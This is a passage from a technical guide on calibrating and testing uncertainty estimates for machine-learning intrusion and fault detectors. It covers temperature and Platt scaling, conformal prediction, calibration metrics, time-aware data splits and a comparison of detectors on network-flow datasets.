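The method fails if the network makes no errors on the calibration set. The best-fitting T is then zero, which gives every prediction a confidence of 100%. This can easily happen in intrusion detection. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy has a 37% chance of making no errors on 1,000 flows. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that the correction cannot raise confidence.

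### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

*Platt scaling* is for two classes. It takes the network's raw score z for "attack" and fits two numbers, a and b:

p(attack) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a × z + b))]

The factor a scales every score, as 1/T does, and b shifts every score up or down, which can correct for the base rate. If half the flows in the original test data were attacks but only one in 10,000 flows in operation is an attack, b = −9.21 with a = 1 gives the same correction as the odds formula used earlier. Fitting gives that value only if the calibration set contains the operational mix.

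Platt scaling also has some protection against small samples. With N attacks in the calibration set, their target is (N + 1)/(N + 2) instead of 1, so the target for ten attacks is 0.92. scikit-learn's guide warns that the method can work poorly when one class is much rarer than the other. *Matrix scaling*, the version for many classes, needs far more parameters, and on CIFAR-100 it raised the 110-layer network's calibration error to 25.5%.

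*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It finds the step function m that minimises

Σ (y_i − m(z_i))², where m never decreases

with y = 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign flow. Suppose five flows, in order of rising score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The example also shows two weaknesses. The second and third flows now tie, although their scores differed, and two attacks were enough to produce a probability of 1. A site that ranks alerts should keep the original scores for the ranking.

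| | Can change | Cannot change | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Overall confidence | The predicted class | Least, but must include some errors |
| Platt scaling | Confidence and the position of the boundary | The order of the alerts (if a is positive) | Suits sets below about 1,000 cases |
| Isotonic regression | Any distortion that preserves order; creates ties | The order of untied alerts | About 1,000 cases or more |

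Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression when the calibration set had fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, and that isotonic regression did at least as well with 1,000 or more. But the rarer class made up at least 3% of their datasets, so 1,000 cases included around 30 or more from that class. If one flow in 10,000 is an attack, a calibration set would need 300,000 labelled flows to include 30 attacks. A practical alternative is to add recorded attacks to the calibration set and correct for the base rate afterwards.

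More flexible methods have a mixed record even with plenty of data. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling beat isotonic regression on most of their image tests, but Hekler and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues used a version of isotonic regression that preserves the predicted class, which may explain part of the difference.

All three methods use only the network's output, so a disguised attack and an ordinary flow with the same raw scores get the same corrected probability. A correction can also make the probabilities less accurate when the data shift. At the two strongest levels of image distortion, every correction that Hekler and colleagues tried worsened the calibration of a network named EVA. Temperature scaling increased its calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034. EVA was underconfident on normal images, so the correction raised its confidence,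 which was the wrong change once the distortion had reduced its accuracy.

### Split conformal prediction for intervals

Scaled probabilities come with no guarantee. *Conformal prediction* uses the errors on a calibration set to build intervals or label sets with a guaranteed average coverage, provided that new data resemble the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*. For a forecast, it works as follows:

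1. Choose the share of misses to tolerate, α. For 99% coverage, α = 0.01.
2. Run the trained network on n calibration cases and record the size of each error, |measured − forecast|.
3. Sort the errors and compute k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. Take the k-th smallest error as the half-width q.
5. For each new input, report forecast ± q.

With 999 calibration errors and 99% coverage, k = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the half-width is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 6 cm, a forecast of 2.04 m becomes an interval from 1.98 to 2.10 m.

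The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from a stable process meet this condition, but successive sensor readings usually don't, because each resembles the one before. A calibration set of 999 one-second readings covers only 17 minutes, perhaps in a single operating state. Taking cases from several months of operation helps. Drift can still break the assumption, so methods such as adaptive conformal inference keep adjusting the intervals after deployment. An attacker who chooses inputs to mislead the network also breaks exchangeability.

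The proof uses only the rank of the new error among all 1,000 errors, the other 999 being the calibration errors. If the cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks (ignoring ties). The interval contains the measured value exactly when the new error is among the 990 smallest of the 1,000, which has probability 990/1,000, or 99%.

This argument does not depend on the network's accuracy or the distribution of the noise. A poor network has larger errors, so its intervals are wider, but the coverage is the same.

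### The minimum size of the calibration set

For 99.9% coverage with 999 errors, k = 1,000 × 0.999 = 999, so the half-width is the largest error in the set. One bad record, such as a reading taken while a technician had unplugged the sensor, would then set the width of every interval. With 998 errors, k is still 999, but there is no 999th error, so no finite interval has the guarantee. In general, n must be at least 1/α − 1:

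| Coverage | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 |

These minimums are too small for most safety uses, because the guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. A plant uses only one calibration set, so its actual coverage may be higher or lower than the target. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage. For a 90% target and 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

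By the same formula, the minimum of 999 calibration cases for 99.9% coverage leaves a 14% chance that the true miss rate is more than twice the 0.1% target. With 9,999 cases, the chance is about 0.5%. An assessor should therefore ask for the size of the calibration set as well as the stated coverage.

### Split conformal prediction for label sets

For a classifier, the procedure needs a different measure of error. The simplest is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label:

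1. For each calibration case, compute s = 1 − p(true label).
2. Take the k-th smallest s as q, with the same k as before.
3. For each new input, report every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.90, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.10. The flow with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gets the set "benign or port scan", and a flow with 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 gets "benign" alone. The network has no label for a new kind of attack, so no set can contain the right answer.

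Label sets can reach their target coverage and still be too large to be useful. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for networks that were trained on bearings from one test rig and then diagnosed bearings from another. The networks chose among four labels and were right only 24% to 36% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The label sets still reached their target of 90% coverage, but only by including 3.0 to 3.8 of the four labels on average.

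### Conformal p-values for alarms

An anomaly detector often has no labelled attacks to learn from, but it can compare a new anomaly score with scores from normal operation. The *conformal p-value* is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 normal calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. If the detector raises an alarm whenever p is at most α, the probability that a normal reading triggers a false alarm is at most α. The same ranking argument proves this.

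In *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, Burger (2025) uses this idea to replace the traditional control chart, which raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its mean. For normally distributed data, that limit gives a false-alarm rate of 0.27%. A conformal limit with α = 0.0027 keeps the same rate when the data are skewed, but needs at least 370 calibration readings.

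The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so strict limits on false alarms require long records. The earlier budget of ten false alarms a day across 100 sensors allowed about 1.2 false alarms per million readings. A p-value that small needs about 864,000 normal readings, hence the ten-day minimum.

The bound does not limit missed attacks. A detector that outputs random numbers also produces valid p-values, and at α = 0.01 it flags 1% of normal readings and only 1% of attacks.

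The bound also doesn't limit the share of alerts that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* for this. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m cases, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × α/m, and flags the cases with the k smallest p-values. In their demonstration on public space shuttle data, with α = 0.2, 18% of the flagged cases were false alarms and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

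This procedure needs even more calibration data. To flag k flows in a batch of 1,000 with a target of 10% false alerts, the k-th smallest p-value must be at most k × 0.0001. With 999 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure can't flag fewer than ten flows. A single attack flow can't be flagged on its own, however extreme its score. With 9,999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, which is low enough to flag a single flow.

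### Rare classes and operating modes

The conformal guarantee is an average over cases, so it can hide poor coverage of a rare class, just as average coverage hid the filling tank earlier. If 1% of flows are attacks, a classifier that always reports the set "benign" has 99% coverage but never includes the correct label for an attack. Guaranteeing coverage for every individual input would prevent this, but Angelopoulos and Bates explain that no method can do so without further assumptions.

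Mei and colleagues claim that their false-alarm rate on normal bearings cannot exceed α, but they derive this from coverage averaged over normal and faulty bearings. Their rule also reports a fault whenever the set contains any fault label, even if it also contains "normal". Only one of the four labels is "normal", so every set with two or more labels raises an alarm. With three or more labels in the average set, most normal bearings would probably have triggered an alarm.

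*Mondrian conformal prediction* guarantees coverage within chosen groups by computing a separate threshold for each. If the groups are operating modes, the engineer groups the calibration errors by mode and uses the threshold for the plant's current mode. Suppose the 999 errors include 900 from a steady tank and 99 from filling. At 99% coverage, the half-width is the 892nd smallest error for the steady tank and the largest error for filling. If only 50 errors came from filling, 99% coverage would be impossible for that mode, and the engineer would have to collect more data or accept 95% coverage, with the 49th smallest error as the half-width.

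When thresholds are set per class, the method tests each candidate label against its own threshold, because the true label of a new flow is unknown. If port scans often get low probabilities, the set might include "port scan" whenever its probability is at least 0.03, but "benign" only when its probability is at least 0.70. A flow with 0.95 for "benign" and 0.05 for "port scan" then gets both labels, whereas the single threshold of 0.10 would have excluded "port scan". However, analysts also receive more sets with two or more labels.

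At 99.9% coverage, every class, including each attack type, needs at least 999 examples of its own. If an attack type makes up one flow in 10,000, collecting that many from ordinary traffic would take about ten million flows. The engineer can instead stage and record attacks, because coverage within a class does not depend on how common the class is, but the recorded attacks must resemble real ones. If a type still has too few examples, merging it with similar types gives a weaker guarantee that the data can support.

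### Noise that varies with load

Basic split conformal prediction gives every prediction interval the same half-width. If the readings scatter more at full load, the intervals are too wide at low load and too narrow at full load. Separate thresholds for low and full load would help, but load usually varies continuously.

*Conformalized quantile regression* trains the network to output a lower and an upper limit for each input. For 90% coverage, these are the 5% and 95% quantiles, the values that 5% and 95% of measurements should fall below. The loss for quantile γ and output t is

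γ × (y − t) if y is above t, and (1 − γ) × (t − y) otherwise

For the 95% quantile, an output 1 cm too low costs 19 times as much as one that is 1 cm too high, which pushes the output up until only about 5% of measurements exceed it. The network's limits may still be wrong, so the engineer corrects them with the calibration set:

1. For each calibration case, compute s = max(lower − y, y − upper), which is negative if y is inside the limits.
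2. Take the k-th smallest s as q.
3. Report the interval from lower − q to upper + q.

Suppose the limits are 1.98 and 2.02 m at low load and 1.90 and 2.10 m at full load. With q = 1 cm, the intervals become 1.97 to 2.03 m and 1.89 to 2.11 m. If the original limits were too wide, q is negative and the intervals shrink. The same q applies at every load, so the network still has to learn how the noise changes with load.

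*PRecover 1.0* (Simm, Beucler and Hoose, 2026) used the method to estimate how fast processes such as rain formation occur in simulated clouds. It used this method rather than the basic version because the rates span many orders of magnitude. The target coverage was apparently 90%, but actual coverage was 88.1% for instantaneous rates and 87.0% for accumulated ones. Coverage should therefore be measured on further data even when the method has a guarantee.

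### Combining conformal correction with an ensemble or a Bayesian network

Conformal prediction can use the spread from an ensemble, MC dropout or a Bayesian neural network in place of quantiles. The engineer divides each calibration error by the standard deviation σ the model gave for that case, takes the k-th smallest ratio as q, and reports forecast ± q × σ. In the earlier example, the ensemble of three predicted 2.04 m with a standard deviation of 5.3 cm. A normal distribution would give a 99% interval of ±14 cm. If the 990th smallest of 999 ratios is 3.1, the corrected interval is ±16 cm.

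The ensemble determines where the intervals are wide, and the calibration set determines their average width. The correction cannot add information that σ lacks. If MC dropout gives nearly the same spread everywhere, the corrected intervals also have nearly the same width everywhere, even at a tank level missing from the training data.

The standard deviation should include the noise as well as the disagreement between ensemble members. Suppose the members differ by only 0.2 cm and sensor noise causes an error of 3 cm. With disagreement alone, the ratio of error to standard deviation is 15, and a few such cases can make every interval far too wide. With 3 cm of noise included, the ratio is about 1.

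A Bayesian neural network's predicted probability density can also serve as the error measure, with a lower density at the measured value counting as a larger error. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this gives the smallest prediction sets on average if the Bayesian assumptions are correct. If the assumptions are wrong, the sets may be larger than necessary but keep their coverage.

For classifiers, the correction has to match the output that the system uses. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction for Architecture-Agnostic Brain Tumor* (2026) fitted a temperature to two underconfident networks with dropout switched off. An average temperature of 0.62 cut their calibration errors from about 0.07 to 0.02. Averaging many dropout passes gives different probabilities, so a temperature fitted to the single pass may not suit them. For an ensemble, the engineer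 should likewise average the members' outputs first and then fit one temperature to the result.

An engineer who wants both a temperature and conformal sets should fit them on separate data. The conformal guarantee assumes that the scoring rule was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration cases, and fitting a temperature to the same cases slightly breaks that condition. With 3,000 labelled cases outside the training set, the engineer could use 500 for the temperature, 1,500 for the conformal threshold and 1,000 to test the result.

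## Testing whether the estimates are right

A correction that fits one month's data can fail on the next month's, so the engineer needs to test it on labelled cases not used for training or correction. These cases should differ from the training data as much as the cases in operation will.

### Splitting the data

Choosing test records at random works badly for sensor logs, because each reading is almost a copy of the one before. The usual method, shuffling the records and setting aside 20% of them, leaves 96% of the test readings with at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, so a model can score well just by looking up the neighbours.

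A model can score much lower on data from a later period than on a random split. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) tested a random forest on water-quality sensors that deliver a reading every one or two seconds. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally, was 0.976 on a random split and 0.341 when the test data came from a later period. The drop may be a different size at other plants, because it was measured in a single chronological run and the labels were produced by applying fixed rules to the same readings.

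Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, separated two causes of such drops: near-copies shared between training and test data, and conditions that change over time. Their random forest scored 0.96 on shuffled half-second windows and 0.93 when they kept contiguous blocks of time together, which removes most of the near-copies. When they trained on everything before a cut-off and tested on the next stretch, the average score over eight cut-offs was 0.88. The score on the last quarter of the record was 0.80. Most of the loss thus came from changing conditions. A network that also took the four previous windows as input had the best shuffled score, 0.99, and the largest drop, to 0.87. A random split can therefore lead the engineer to choose the wrong model. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026)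 found that a split by time reversed the ranking of two families of models on ship data.

Splitting the data by time does not help if each attack has its own recording session, because the model can learn to recognise the session. Hoque and colleagues used such data, so they treat their scores as an upper limit. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) examined a dataset in which one machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows in six of the seven attack categories. Splitting flows at random, instead of keeping each capture session whole, raised the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points.

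The right split depends on what the engineer wants to claim:

| Claim | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|
| The estimates will hold next month | The latest period |
| They will hold on another machine or site | Every record from that machine or site |
| They will reveal a new kind of attack | Every flow from one attack family, repeated for each family |

Information can also leak through smaller choices. If a window of 20 flows moves forward by five flows at a time, consecutive windows share 15 flows. *ST-GAT* (2026) avoids this overlap by moving the window by its full length. Repeated records can also leak information. The dataset in *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) had 2.54 million rows but only 2.02 million distinct inputs. Keeping identical rows on the same side of the split still leaves near-copies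 from the same session on both sides. The averages and ranges used to scale the inputs must also come from the training period alone.

These errors are common even in good research. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls, and every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, the model at least partly used information that would not be available in practice, such as future data or the test set itself. Choosing an alert threshold on the test data is a related error. Arp and colleagues also warn against removing cases with uncertain labels from the test set. Uncertainty estimates matter most in those cases, such as network flows that analysts disagree about.

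### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check a classifier's calibration, the engineer sorts the test cases into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted label. A *reliability diagram* plots the accuracy in each bin against the mean confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the distances from the diagonal:

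ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. Here is an invented example with 1,000 flows and two classes, so confidence is never below 0.5:

| Confidence | Flows | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
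| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.0200 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.0180 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.058. The classifier is overconfident in every bin except the first.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose that, of the 600 flows in the last bin, 300 have a confidence of 0.97 and are all classified correctly, while the other 300 have a confidence of 0.99 and 90% are classified correctly. The first group is underconfident and the second is overconfident, so their errors partly cancel within the bin. Putting the two groups in separate bins raises the ECE to 0.076, although no prediction has changed.

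Too many bins cause the opposite problem by making the ECE too high. A bin with 20 cases and a true accuracy of 0.9 will have a gap of about 0.05 by chance, so a perfectly calibrated classifier tested on 300 cases in 15 such bins will have an ECE of about 0.05. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), this kind of bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins is small compared with the number of cases.

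*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. It fits a correction to four-fifths of the test data, measures how much the correction improves predictions on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. On average, the estimate is not above the true calibration error, because a poor correction can only miss some of that error. In two-class tests with a known true error, this approach overestimated it in 13–34% of cases, while most methods that fit and evaluate on the same data did so in 69–98%. Reporting both kinds of estimate gives a rough range for the true error.

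ECE also barely reflects poor calibration on rare classes. For example, a detector might label 9,900 of 10,000 flows as benign with perfectly calibrated confidence and raise alerts on the other 100 with a confidence of 0.95. If only 30 of those 100 are attacks, the ECE is 0.01 × 0.65 = 0.0065. That is an excellent score, but the analyst sees only the alerts, where the confidence is too high by 65 percentage points. The engineer should therefore compute the ECE for alerts separately.

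### A check on any reported ECE

The ECE can never be smaller than the difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b| ≥ |accuracy − mean confidence|

Gaps between accuracy and confidence with opposite signs cancel in the overall difference but not in the ECE, so the ECE can't be smaller than the size of the overall difference. In the five-bin example, accuracy is 0.842 and mean confidence is 0.895, a difference of 0.053, and the ECE is 0.058. If a classifier is reported to have 99% accuracy, a mean confidence of 0.90 and an ECE of 0.02, at least one of the figures is wrong, because the overall difference is 0.09.

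The same reasoning helps with very large values. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time and has a reported ECE of 0.8. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.05 of that, because confidence can't exceed accuracy in any bin by more than the bin's error rate. At least 0.75 must therefore be underconfidence, which puts the mean confidence between 0.15 and 0.25. This is impossible with two or three classes, because the most probable class always has a probability of at least one third.

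A very high expected calibration error (ECE) is often more likely to come from a mistake in the calculation than from a poorly calibrated network. One easy mistake is to use the probability of an attack, instead of the probability of the predicted label, when checking confidence against accuracy. Suppose a network gives 90% of flows an attack probability of 0.02, and its "benign" label is right for 98% of them. Its predictions for these flows are perfectly calibrated, but the mistaken calculation gives them a gap of 0.96, which makes the ECE at least 0.86.

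### Brier score and log loss

Both of these scores judge each prediction directly, without bins. For a two-class detector that gives an attack probability p, with y = 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign flow:

- Brier score = average of (p − y)²
- log loss = average of −ln(probability given to the true class)

With more than two classes, the Brier score sums the squared errors over the classes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then divide this sum by the number of classes, but others do not, so a report has to state which version it uses.

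Log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If a detector gives a real attack a probability of 0.01, the Brier score for that flow is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. At a probability of 0.001, the Brier score hardly changes, but the log loss rises to 6.9. Log loss is infinite at a probability of zero, so one missed attack can dominate the average. Log loss is the better choice if the site's alert threshold is a very small probability, but the Brier score is more stable when some labels are wrong.

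The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, but each combines calibration error with the uncertainty that would remain after perfect recalibration, so neither score alone can show which of the two is the problem. Both also look good when attacks are rare. If one flow in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that always outputs 0.0001 has a Brier score of about 0.0001. A detector that scores 0.00008 improves on that by only 20%, and this percentage is more informative than the raw score.

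### Coverage and interval width

For a forecast with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the two basic measures are

- coverage = share of cases with l ≤ y ≤ u
- mean width = average of u − l

Intervals can reach any coverage if they are wide enough, so the *interval score* takes both width and coverage into account. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the score is the interval's width plus a penalty when the measured value falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α times the distance from the value to the nearest end of the interval, so the factor is 40 for a 95% target. Lower scores are better. If intervals of ±6 cm miss 5% of readings by an average of 2 cm, their average score is 12 + 40 × 0.05 × 2 = 16 cm, compared with 100 cm for intervals of ±50 cm that never miss.

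As in the earlier example of the filling tank, average coverage can hide failures concentrated in critical hours. In a month of 720 hours, 95% coverage allows 36 hours of misses, enough for the intervals to fail throughout six start-ups of six hours each. The engineer should compute coverage for each operating mode, count misses above and below the interval separately, and record the longest run of consecutive misses. For a tank that can overflow, a miss above the interval matters more than one below it.

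### The accuracy-rejection curve

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier may not help choose which cases to pass to a person. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) therefore judges that choice with a rejection curve rather than expected calibration error (ECE).

To draw an accuracy-rejection curve, the engineer ranks the test cases by uncertainty, rejects the most uncertain ones in growing numbers, and plots the accuracy of the rest. The five-bin example gives these points:

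| Reject confidence below | Share rejected | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0% | 84.2% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 85.5% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 87.4% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 90.3% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 95.0% |

With perfect ranking, accuracy would reach 100% after rejecting the 15.8% of flows that are misclassified. Random rejection would leave accuracy at 84.2%. This detector falls between the two, and reviewers must check many flows for each error they remove. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot improve the curve, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

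A steep initial rise in the curve means that the most uncertain cases contain many errors, so a small review team is enough. If the curve flattens early, further reviews are mostly wasted. The most worrying curve falls again when only the most confident predictions remain. This means that some errors have the highest confidence of all, as a disguised attack might, so a stricter threshold will not send them to an analyst.

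Many papers plot the error rate instead of accuracy and call the accepted share "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of intervals. They often summarise the curve by the area under it, which averages over rejection rates that no site would use. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) notes that even the version of this area meant to measure ranking alone depends on overall accuracy. It is more useful to read the curve at the number of cases that the analysts can handle. Where attacks are rare, accuracy is near 100% at every point, so the engineer should plot the number of missed attacks among the accepted flows.

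### Out-of-distribution inputs at a fixed false-alarm rate

Earlier sections mostly gave AUROC for the detection of unfamiliar inputs. AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including 30% and 60%, which no operator would tolerate. A test for practical use fixes the rate first:

1. Choose a false-alarm rate from the alert budget.
2. Set the threshold on normal data kept out of training, so that only this share of normal inputs exceeds it.
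3. Measure the share of unfamiliar inputs above the threshold.
4. Measure the false-alarm rate again on later normal data.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks when its threshold is set for a low false-alarm rate. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, removed one attack family at a time from the training data and set each threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. On unseen port scans, a boosted-tree detector had an AUROC of 0.949 but caught only 10% of the flows. Most of the port scans scored higher than most benign traffic but still fell below the threshold. An autoencoder trained only on benign traffic averaged an AUROC of 0.90 over six unseen families but detected under 5% of their flows.

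Zaro's last results show why the fourth step and repeated training runs are necessary. On later traffic, the false-alarm rate was 1.4% to 1.6% instead of the intended 1%, which means 4,000 to 6,000 extra false alarms a day at a site with a million daily flows. One neural network caught 88% of unseen botnet flows in one training run and none in the other four. The runs used different random samples and starting weights.

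The same test should include a simple baseline. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from an ensemble of autoencoders, with a rule that only counts packets in ten-second windows. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rule detected 99.6% of the malicious packets in a recorded botnet infection, and Kitsune detected 88.2%. The infection in that recording was so conspicuous that detecting it was weak evidence of how good either method is.

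### Sampling error

A measured coverage is itself an estimate. For n independent cases and a true coverage c, its standard error is

√(c × (1 − c) / n)

With 300 cases and a true coverage of 95%, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. A measured coverage between 92.5% and 97.5% is therefore consistent with a true coverage of 95%. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point takes 1,900 cases. Demonstrating very low failure rates takes far more, which matters for any safety claim.

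Successive sensor readings are not independent. When one reading falls outside its interval, the next probably does too, so 300 readings contain less information than 300 independent cases. The engineer can estimate the real standard error from blocks of time:

1. Divide the test period into B blocks of equal length, each longer than a typical run of misses.
2. Compute the coverage in each block.
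3. Divide the standard deviation of these values by √B.

Suppose ten blocks of 30 readings contain 0, 0, 1, 0, 9, 0, 1, 0, 4 and 0 misses. Overall coverage is 285/300, or 95%. The standard deviation between blocks is 2.9 misses, or 9.7 points, which gives a standard error of 9.7/√10 = 3.1 points. That is more than twice the estimate that assumes independent readings, so the 300 readings give about as much information on coverage as 50 independent ones. With so few blocks, Student's t distribution gives a 95% range of about ±7 points, so the true coverage could be as low as 88%.

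If longer blocks give a clearly larger standard error, the original blocks were too short. Results from fewer than about ten blocks are unreliable, and fixing this usually requires a longer test period, not a higher sampling rate. For network data, a block can be a day or a capture session. Five thousand flows from one denial-of-service attack are closer to one independent observation than to 5,000. The same method works for accuracy, detection rates and false-alarm rates.

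### A minimum reporting list

Published work often omits the details that an assessor needs. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) examined 18 surveys of data for industrial intrusion detection. Only two fully addressed how researchers set their thresholds, and none addressed tests on streaming data. A test report should give at least:

- the rule for splitting the data, with dates, sites, sessions and attack families on each side
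- the number of test cases, attacks and separate periods or sessions
- the data used to set each correction and threshold
- accuracy, mean confidence and ECE, with the bins and the number of cases in each, and the ECE for alerts alone
- the Brier score or log loss, next to that of a constant forecast at the base rate
- coverage and mean interval width for each operating mode, and the longest run of misses
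- the accuracy-rejection curve, with the analysts' capacity marked on it
- the detection rate for each unseen attack family at a stated false-alarm rate, the false-alarm rate on later data, and the delay before detection
- standard errors from blocks of time, and the spread between training runs
- the same measures for a simple baseline, such as one network's softmax score or a limit on packet counts

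## Evidence from network intrusion detection

*Enhancing trustworthiness in ML-based network intrusion detection with uncertainty quantification* (Talpini, Sartori and Savi, 2024) compared seven detectors on three tasks: rejecting doubtful predictions, choosing which flows to label, and recognising attacks missing from the training data.

The experiments used two public datasets of labelled network flows. ToN-IoT has 16.9 million flows from a test network of internet-connected devices, with nine attack classes and benign traffic. CIC-IDS, from 2017, has 2.5 million flows and 11 attack classes, after three classes with only a few dozen flows each were removed. Timestamps and network addresses were deleted so that the models could not memorise when an attack happened or which machine sent it.

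The experiments imitated new attacks by removing roughly 30%, 60% or 80% of the classes from training, always starting with the rarest. In the hardest test on ToN-IoT, the detectors were trained only on benign traffic and network scanning.

### The detectors and the distance correction

The baseline was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. An *energy score*, −ln Σ exp(z), measures novelty from the same network's raw scores z. *Deep deterministic uncertainty* (DDU) fits a Gaussian to the hidden features of each class and treats low density as a sign of novelty. The comparison also included a Bayesian network trained by variational inference, a random forest of 25 trees, and the energy-based flow classifier, a statistical model. It did not include a deep ensemble of neural networks or MC dropout.

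The seventh detector adds a distance correction to the Bayesian network:

1. Add each layer's input to its output, which reduces feature collapse.
2. After training, fit one Gaussian to the features in the last hidden layer.
3. Set a threshold t at the 99.5th percentile of the Mahalanobis distances on validation data.
4. For a flow at a distance d above t, add δ = 2ε × [1/(1 + exp(1 − d/t)) − ½] to both the total and the epistemic uncertainty. Here ε is the entropy when all classes have equal probability, and the total cannot exceed ε.

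With seven known classes, ε is 2.81 bits. The correction adds 1.3 bits for a flow at twice the threshold distance and 2.7 bits for one at five times, unless the flow reaches the cap first. About 0.5% of known flows also exceed the threshold, but the correction is very small just above it.

One weakness is the use of a single Gaussian for all the classes. A new attack whose features fall between those of two known classes can be close to the overall mean, so its flow gets no correction.

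### Results on unseen attacks

The last two columns of the table give the average share of unseen attacks detected at false-alarm rates from 0% to 20%. Guessing scores 0.10 and a perfect detector scores 1. Each value is an average over the three sets of removed classes.

| Detector | Accuracy on known classes (ToN-IoT / CIC-IDS) | Unseen attacks, ToN-IoT | Unseen attacks, CIC-IDS |
|---|---|---|---|
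| Standard network | 91.8% / 96.4% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Energy score | 91.5% / 96.5% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| DDU | 92.6% / 97.1% | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian network | 96.6% / 99.0% | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Bayesian network with distance correction | 96.5% / 98.9% | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Random forest | 98.3% / 99.0% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Energy-based flow classifier | 85.1% / 98.9% | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The distance correction helped on both datasets, but the random forest did about as well without it. The corrected network's scores varied less on ToN-IoT, ranging from 0.69 to 0.74 across the three tests, compared with 0.63 to 0.79 for the forest.

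On CIC-IDS, even the best detector missed more than half of the unseen attacks on average, at false-alarm rates that no site could accept. In the hardest ToN-IoT test, the corrected network detected more attacks than the other detectors only at false-alarm rates between about 7% and 40%. Most sites need a rate far below 1%, so its lead in that range has little practical value.

The Bayesian networks' advantage is clearer in the accuracy-rejection curves. As the detectors rejected more uncertain flows, the accuracy of the Bayesian networks and the random forest rose throughout. The standard network's accuracy rose and then fell, which, as described earlier, is a warning sign of highly confident errors. These curves come from known classes. Talpini and colleagues also do not mention keeping time periods or capture sessions apart when they split the data, so near-copies of training flows in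 the test data may have made the test easier.

The Bayesian networks made ten passes per flow and took about 20 microseconds, compared with 2 for a standard network and 1 for the forest. At that speed, an ordinary eight-core workstation can still process 50,000 flows a second. The tenfold slowdown therefore matters little for flow records, but it could be a problem on a small device or when a detector inspects every packet.

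### A calibration table that cannot be right

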